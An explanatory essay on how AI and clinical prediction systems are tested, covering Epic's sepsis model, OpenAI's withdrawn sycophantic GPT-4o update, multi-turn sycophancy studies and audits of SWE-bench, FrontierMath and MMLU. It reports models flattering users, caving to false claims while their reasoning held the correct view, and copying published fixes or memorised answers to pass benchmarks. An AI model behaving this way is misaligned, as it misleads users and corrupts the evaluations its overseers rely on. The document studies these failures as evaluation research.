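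The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases than it expected. Epic's 2021 reply was right that a threshold has to come from local data.

The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, and the test left out patients who developed sepsis before a reliable score was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

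Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past patient encounters, then ran it without showing doctors the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters in 2024. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one case.

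Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's check. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign that staff suspect sepsis. The first version's worst fault therefore seems mostly gone. They found no drift over five and a half months, which is a short time to look for it.

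Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, after testing the new version at three Massachusetts hospitals without retraining it. In the usual kind of test, they compared patients' highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began with the highest score that other patients had during their whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one.

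But staff don't know when sepsis will begin. So Tuttle and colleagues also tested, hour by hour, whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. On this test, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53. Muting after an early false alarm can suppress a later, useful alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting and found that it greatly reduces the number of alerts, so a hospital needs to test its muting rule as well as the model.

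Many hospitals have not moved to the new version. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using it and that more than 100 still had the original, three years after its replacement came out and four years after the Michigan test. To switch, staff have to connect the new model to their records, retrain it and choose a new threshold, but the new version did better at every site and every threshold that Wong, Currey and colleagues tried. Putting off the switch looks like neglected maintenance at a hospital that still acts on the old alerts.

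### Who tests a hospital's AI

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those got some from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. So about a quarter of all US hospitals were using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally.

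Figures for the following year look better in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal survey brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025). According to Healthcare Dive's coverage of the brief, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, 74% checked it for bias and 79% did some monitoring after launch. The rise from 61% to 82% may not be a real trend, because Nong and colleagues counted only tests on a hospital's own data, and a hospital can answer yes to a general question about evaluation after looking at a few of its models.

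Testing takes skilled people. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans*. Robert Califf said while head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025). The studies from Michigan and Mass General Brigham suggest this is too strong, at least for measuring accuracy, but those are large academic centres with their own researchers.

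Local testing would probably save a hospital of that size more staff time than it takes. Stanford's audits took about 58 hours per model. In the Michigan test, the sepsis model gave alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations in ten and a half months. If each alert took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 1,160 hours. An audit that helped staff avoid one in twenty of those checks, where the check was unnecessary, would save as many hours as it took in under a year.

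An audit at a small rural hospital takes about as long as one at a larger hospital but saves far less work, and the hospital may not have enough cases to give a clear answer. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them. With about 50 cases, a hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60% could be confident only that the true figure was between about 46% and 74%. Unsurprisingly, Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in larger health systems. Some of the poorer hospitals may be right not to do their own testing, but someone still needs to test the models used on their patients.

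Federal policy has put little pressure on hospitals to do this work. Nong's team suggested that some skip it because of the cost, a lack of skills or financial incentives, or a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, halting safety and transparency requirements for developers, according to the same article. The FDA does review some products, and in 2026 it cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins University. Clearance can catch a badly designed product before it spreads, but it doesn't establish which threshold a particular hospital should use or detect when that hospital's patients have changed.

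Those jobs belong with the hospital, because only the hospital has the data. But the fault in Epic's first version was the same for every customer, so one good test before release could have found it for all of them. Epic was in the best position to pay for that test. A hospital that runs the test itself bears the whole cost, and hundreds of others benefit if it publishes the results. The model had been on the market for three years before Michigan's researchers published theirs.

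## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. Unlike the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, ChatGPT's users found the fault in only about two days. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and some of its staff had noticed that something was wrong.

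### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

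When a user jokingly asked the updated ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a more serious case, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations in praise of hunger and got them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's accounts.

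### How ratings can reward agreement

The last stage of GPT-4o's training was reinforcement learning. The model wrote replies to a prompt, several reward signals scored them, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

User ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked the answer, and people who ask for advice often can't tell whether the advice they get is good.

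An example with invented numbers shows how a little extra weight on ratings can change what a model learns. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × rating score

where *w* is the weight on users' ratings. An honest reply about the cereal cafe gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from users. A flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
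|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Two changes that each raised the weight by 0.2 would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed.

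Evidence on whether people's ratings favour agreement is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of the gap came from cases where agreeing was appropriate.

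In two of the datasets, though, people often preferred the more agreeable reply even when the user's claim was wrong, unsupported or disputed. One was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the third dataset, Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values. Chatbot Arena votes are probably more like thumbs-up feedback than the Community Alignment data are.

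People may also be more likely to return to a chatbot that flatters them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. A company that judges an update by whether users return could easily mistake sycophancy for an improvement.

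### What each check showed

OpenAI first ran offline tests, which used fixed questions to assess the model's personality and its ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. None of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

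Separate safety tests could block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and bad answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts), but it had used these tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

Expert testers then talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The team thought the new version was too eager to keep people talking and validated them with over-the-top language.

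The good results that outweighed this warning came largely from live trials, in which OpenAI gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. The users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were also more likely to return to it daily.

These trials were poorly suited to catching the model's flattery. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well because of it. Epic's own test of its sepsis model had a similar weakness.

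OpenAI released HH because of positive signals from trial users, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and live trials over the judgment of people who had talked to the model.

### Whether OpenAI underinvested

A basic sycophancy test would have been cheap for a company of OpenAI's size. It requires people to write messages in which users make mistakes or seek praise, and people or another model to grade the replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had developed such a test in 2022, and that OpenAI had started but not finished its own.

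With so many users, a test could have been worthwhile even if it benefited each of them only slightly. If a week of flattery did the average user one cent's worth of harm (an invented figure), the total for 500 million users would be $5 million. A test with a one-in-ten chance of preventing the release would then have been worth $500,000, probably well above its cost.

Whether it would have had that chance depends on how OpenAI used the score. The company might have released the update anyway if it had treated the score like those for hallucination and deception. But a score would probably have helped the testers, who had only their impressions to set against favourable statistics.

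So leaving the test unfinished looks like underinvestment, but OpenAI also made poor use of a warning it already had. The old version still worked, and the company had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a two-week delay to investigate would have done it little harm. But testers may often feel that an update is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a record of past warnings, which we would need to judge how seriously it should have taken this one.

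OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is harder to excuse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to its March version, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too "sycophant-y". OpenAI was fully aware of the problem but accepted some of it to keep gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o, with an adjusted system prompt, remained the default until August. OpenAI's two public accounts describe the restored version only as more balanced.

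It's hard to say how much harm the update did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These were not limited to the few days when the update was live, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits alleging that it was responsible for wrongful deaths. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide since March and died in April. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

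### Less time for testing

Two weeks before the update, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article, which draws on conversations with eight people familiar with the tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release.

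The article also reports that OpenAI had committed to training versions of its models for misuse, for instance on virology data, to find out how dangerous they could become. Such tests are expensive because they require outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI had done them only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. A former employee also objected that the company tested near-final versions of its models rather than the ones it released.

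OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the near-final versions were "basically identical" to the released ones. Automation is a reasonable answer for faults that testers already know how to check for, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but it is a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester's point that people needed two months to find some of the dangers.

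Criddle's article is about the risks of powerful new models, not the GPT-4o update. A shortage of time does not explain the update's failure well, because testers noticed the problem before release. Extra weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to finish its sycophancy test or to follow trial users for longer. Following users for longer might have been useful, because OpenAI thought it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

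### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the live trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, released that August, by grading replies for sycophancy and using the grades as a reward signal. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

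The live figures are more convincing than the offline score. A model trained on a sycophancy grade should do well on a similar test, even if it has also learned to flatter in ways the grader misses. Both comparisons used a version of GPT-4o that was still fairly sycophantic.

OpenAI followed this with an update in October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described alignment tests that could block even internal use of a model, and tests of emotional reliance for users under 18.

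Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users disliked the safer model, GPT-5, because they found it colder. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model was not connecting with people. OpenAI then let customers choose a friendlier personality.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Tests by outside researchers suggest that sycophancy is still common, especially when a user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who would not back down. It argued with another model for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. A hundred of the conversations started from a false factual claim, such as that traffic lights weigh cars with sensors in the road, and a hundred from a stereotype. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it asserted the false claim as its own view.

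| Model | False fact: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: gave in within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact results include two to eight questions per model that the model did not answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have improved its own score, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the results do not estimate how often people encounter the problem, but they show how much a short test can miss. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed a stereotype within five turns but did so in a fifth of the longer conversations.

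More knowledge would not have prevented many of these failures. Tang and colleagues analysed cases where they could read a model's reasoning, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note was missing from its reply.

Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made its sycophancy worse. Tests that include no information about the user would miss this effect.

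Developers report progress on their own tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as markedly lower than in the previous Sonnet model. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. The researchers found that nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but that the tendency to agree with users had grown. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic compared two of its own models and the Stanford researchers looked at a trend over years.

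Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only counted agreement would score these replies as an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by first judging whether the user's claim is valid, then counting agreement as a fault only when the claim needed correcting. This requires sound judgement about every claim, including moral ones, so a good sycophancy test takes more work than the basic one OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

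## Coding and mathematics benchmarks: what audits found in 2026

Grading a sycophancy test takes judgement, but a computer can grade code by running it and a mathematics answer by comparing it with an answer key. AI companies therefore rely heavily on coding and mathematics benchmarks, and OpenAI ran both kinds before releasing the GPT-4o update. But people still have to write the tests and answer keys, and in 2026 reviewers found faults in roughly 30% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark and 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark.

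### How SWE-bench grades a code change

SWE-bench came out in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts with a reported bug or missing feature that the project's programmers have since dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

To get credit, the model must then pass every test in two sets that it never sees. The tests in one set failed on the old code and passed after the programmers' fix, so they check whether the problem is gone. The tests in the other set passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else.

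The programmers wrote the first set of tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can fail them even if it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. A user complained that the diagrams left out type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The programmers' fix added a small function called `get_annotation`.

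The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`. If a model gets the diagrams right but names its function `read_hint`, Python stops with an import error before running any tests, and the model fails the task. The complaint never mentioned `get_annotation`, so a model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it.

Other tests cover work that the task leaves out. One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library whose programmers fixed three reported bugs at once. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

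### Two reviews of the same tasks

OpenAI knew about such faults by 2024, when it had expert software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept only 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified, which other developers widely adopted.

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the cause was the models or the tasks, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, in 18.8% they checked for something that wasn't in the task description, and 5.1% had other faults.

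The 59.4% applies only to the 138 re-reviewed tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Models are more likely to fail a task if its tests are unfair, so the rate among the other 362 tasks is presumably lower, though probably not zero. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models judge all 500 tasks, and both considered the tests too strict in 117 of them (23%).

Many faults got past three reviewers because, to see that a test is unfair, a reviewer has to imagine a correct fix that nobody has written yet. An unfair test is much easier to spot when a correct fix has already failed it, and in 2024 there were fewer such fixes to look at.

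Unfair tasks also matter more as models improve. When a model fails 300 of the 500 tasks, 82 unfair ones are easy to overlook. The best model in early 2026 failed only about 95, so unfair tasks could have made up most of its failures.

### Models that remembered the answers

The audit also found contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench's tasks and their fixes are public, and many developers train models on code from the same projects. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One task came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1.

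OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task, the original fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to get each model to reveal what it had memorized. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI did not report how many tasks the models had memorized.

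Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has seen the fix knows the hidden detail an unfair test requires, so it gains most on the tasks that a solver who hasn't seen the fix would fail. Part of the score then measures what was in the training data.

### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended in February and rejected in July

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Pro has 731 public tasks, which are generally longer than Verified's and cover several programming languages. Its creators added written requirements to each task to make up for vague reports. OpenAI tested Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, but its announcement describes no comparable review of Pro's tests.

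The next day, a critic who had audited 100 random Pro tasks with Claude's help warned people not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the feature that the task asked for. In one task, the project's programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the task's tests predate the correction. For "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4", the operator should return "true", but the tests require "false", so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

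In July OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on Pro had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286:

- AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
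- Five engineers judged each task from the description, the tests and the original fix before they looked at the AI's analysis. They counted 249, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group checked the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts are too low if the filter missed anything.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had scored 80.3%, but no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, and on others a model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail.

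OpenAI invested seriously in its 2024 review, and some of the faults it missed were hard to see at the time. Its February recommendation that the field change benchmarks is harder to defend. If 30% of the tasks were broken, reading 50 at random would have uncovered about 15 broken ones, and one outsider had already read 100 tasks. Skipping such a check before making the recommendation looks like underinvestment, although OpenAI corrected the mistake within five months.

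### Repairing Pro

SWE-Bench Pro received an official correction, which ImageNet never did for its mislabelled photos. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version released by Scale AI, which created the original, and Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

That makes 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, but this figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 30%. Of the repairs, 228 changed the grading setup or a note about it. The grader had often been running a project's full test suite when it needed only a few tests, and it sometimes ran out of memory. Another 119 repairs added requirements that the tests checked but the instructions had left out, as in the pylint case.

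Dan and colleagues gave the edited instructions to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, and accepted the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This is slow, but it directly tests for the fault that reviewers had kept missing, since a programmer who had never heard of `get_annotation` would almost certainly have failed the pylint task. When the tests were at fault, they dropped the task, because rewriting a test can easily make it too weak.

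They also cut off internet access during the test. A leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had contributed almost 16 points to its score.

On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The repaired benchmark could therefore barely distinguish between the best models at release, though it still separates weaker ones. The release also includes a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0% and the models rank differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on the full benchmark but 29 points behind it on the hard set.

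Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. In 29 of them, the instructions left out something that the reference solution did and most of the models that passed did not. DeepSWE's official tests evidently don't check for it, so models could pass without it. But tightening the tests to match the reference solution would make them unfair, because they would require something the instructions don't mention.

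### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, had 350 original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader checks that answer against the recorded one. Epoch has published only 12 problems, which helps prevent contamination. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

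Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the true rate. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and had people check them. The version released on 12 June corrects 135 problems and drops 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That is 42% of the original 350 problems, more than four times the earlier 10% estimate.

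There had been earlier warnings about FrontierMath. An outside reader reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the first example problem Epoch made public was nonsense as stated. The mathematician who wrote it agreed, and Epoch fixed the error, which apparently nobody had noticed before. In January 2026 Epoch corrected another public problem, for which several models had been correctly answering a question other than the intended one.

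Secrecy probably made the errors in FrontierMath last longer. Keeping its problems private reduced the risk of contamination, but it also meant that hardly anyone could read them and point out mistakes. SWE-bench's tests are public, so thousands of programmers can read and criticize them, though models can also learn the solutions.

If Epoch had carefully checked 30 random problems, it would probably have found about a dozen errors, enough to rule out an error rate of 10%. But a problem that takes days to solve also takes a long time to check, and before 2026 Epoch would have needed scarce mathematicians for nearly all of that work, so its neglect is easier to excuse than OpenAI's failure to sample Pro.

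The hardest part of FrontierMath had 48 private problems, each worth about two percentage points, so small corrections can matter. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI fixed two problems in January, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement. Five OpenAI model versions had solved the problem with the faulty grader. Epoch reran the problem with the corrected statement on models that had scored above 10% on the benchmark, and only two of those five versions solved it.

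A physics audit shows how much scores can change when experts correct a whole benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) had faculty and graduate researchers review six benchmarks in their own subfields. They found that most of the answers they examined that had been marked wrong were due to grading mistakes, incorrect recorded solutions or ambiguous questions, rather than errors by the model. After the experts repaired or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark, HLE-Physics, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The scores before and after the corrections are not from exactly the same test, because some questions were removed.

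### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU, an older benchmark, has 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the answer key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these. The answer key was wrong on all 63, and the models were right on 61.

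One question is about what happens to American net exports and GDP when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The recorded answer was that both fall, but GDP stays the same because it counts what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumer spending, and the import subtracts an equal amount from net exports.

The 2024 review had already caught 34 of the 63 errors that Yue and Vance's method found, so 29 were new. The method probably missed others, because models often share a mistake or disagree with one another. It found only 34, or 40%, of the 85 wrong answers known from the 2024 review. If it found the same share of the unknown ones, the questions that review had not covered contain about 70 errors, including the 29 new ones.

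Errors in a popular benchmark also spread to other benchmarks that reuse its questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. Its builders used a language model to write the extra options, and some of these were also defensible answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong answers in JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge other models' replies, back to MMLU-Pro. The result is a minor data cascade, in which a model that judges those replies correctly loses points because of a mistake in MMLU-Pro.

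### What broken tasks do to a comparison

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 300 are broken and mark every correct solution as wrong. Model A can solve 98% of the other 700 and model B can solve 94% (all the numbers are invented). In the last column, B has also memorised the hidden details of 40 broken tasks from its training data.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
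| Sound tasks solved, out of 700 | 686 | 658 | 658 |
| Broken tasks passed, out of 300 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 68.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

A model that has not memorised answers to the broken tasks can score at most 70%. On the sound tasks, B fails three times as often as A, 42 times against 14, which could matter a lot to someone choosing a model to work unsupervised. With the broken tasks included, B fails 342 times, only 9% more than A's 314. A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, so chance differences between runs can more easily hide it. A still leads if both models fail every broken task, but B, the weaker model, scores higher if it alone has memorised the answers to 40 of them.

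### When the order of models survives

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better may not care that both scores are too low. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that their main scientific value is in ranking models, and that rankings hold up far better than scores. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt tested this in 2024 with ImageNot, a dataset about as large as ImageNet but with different categories and with labels from web captions that were not checked by hand. When they retrained well-known image models on it, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

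Medical benchmarks provide some support. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on four sets of medical questions and found 107 questions that every model got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which suggests that many of the recorded answers were wrong. Questions that every model gets wrong lower all scores equally, so they can't affect the models' ranking. Removing 125 questions with doubtful answers raised scores by 2 to 3 points and barely changed the ranking, although no clinician had confirmed that those answers were wrong.

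Broken questions can affect some models' scores more than others. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place once researchers corrected the errors. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard passed an average of 31% of the tasks with overly strict tests. Loosening those tests would give each entry between 33 and 60 more tasks. The gap between two entries could therefore change by as much as 5.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the best score had improved in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

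Weak tests can also change the rankings. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the solutions that had passed then failed, and all 30 top entries changed rank. Entries near the top of a leaderboard often score so close together that a change of rank means little, but the result is still a reason to distrust small differences. Rankings seem most reliable when the gaps are wide and the models had no chance to learn the answers.

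Some decisions depend on a model's actual score, not just its rank. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses measurements of its models' abilities to make decisions about safety and release. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that could solve 75% of the tasks in some dangerous field. On the 1,000-task benchmark above, even a model that could do every task would score 70%, so the safeguards would never apply. Contamination would cause the opposite mistake, by triggering safeguards for a model that had only memorised the answers.

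Forecasters also need correct scores. In early 2026, they could have read slow progress on SWE-bench Verified as a limit on models' abilities, when it was at least partly caused by tests that rejected correct solutions.

### What AI reviewers find and what people still catch

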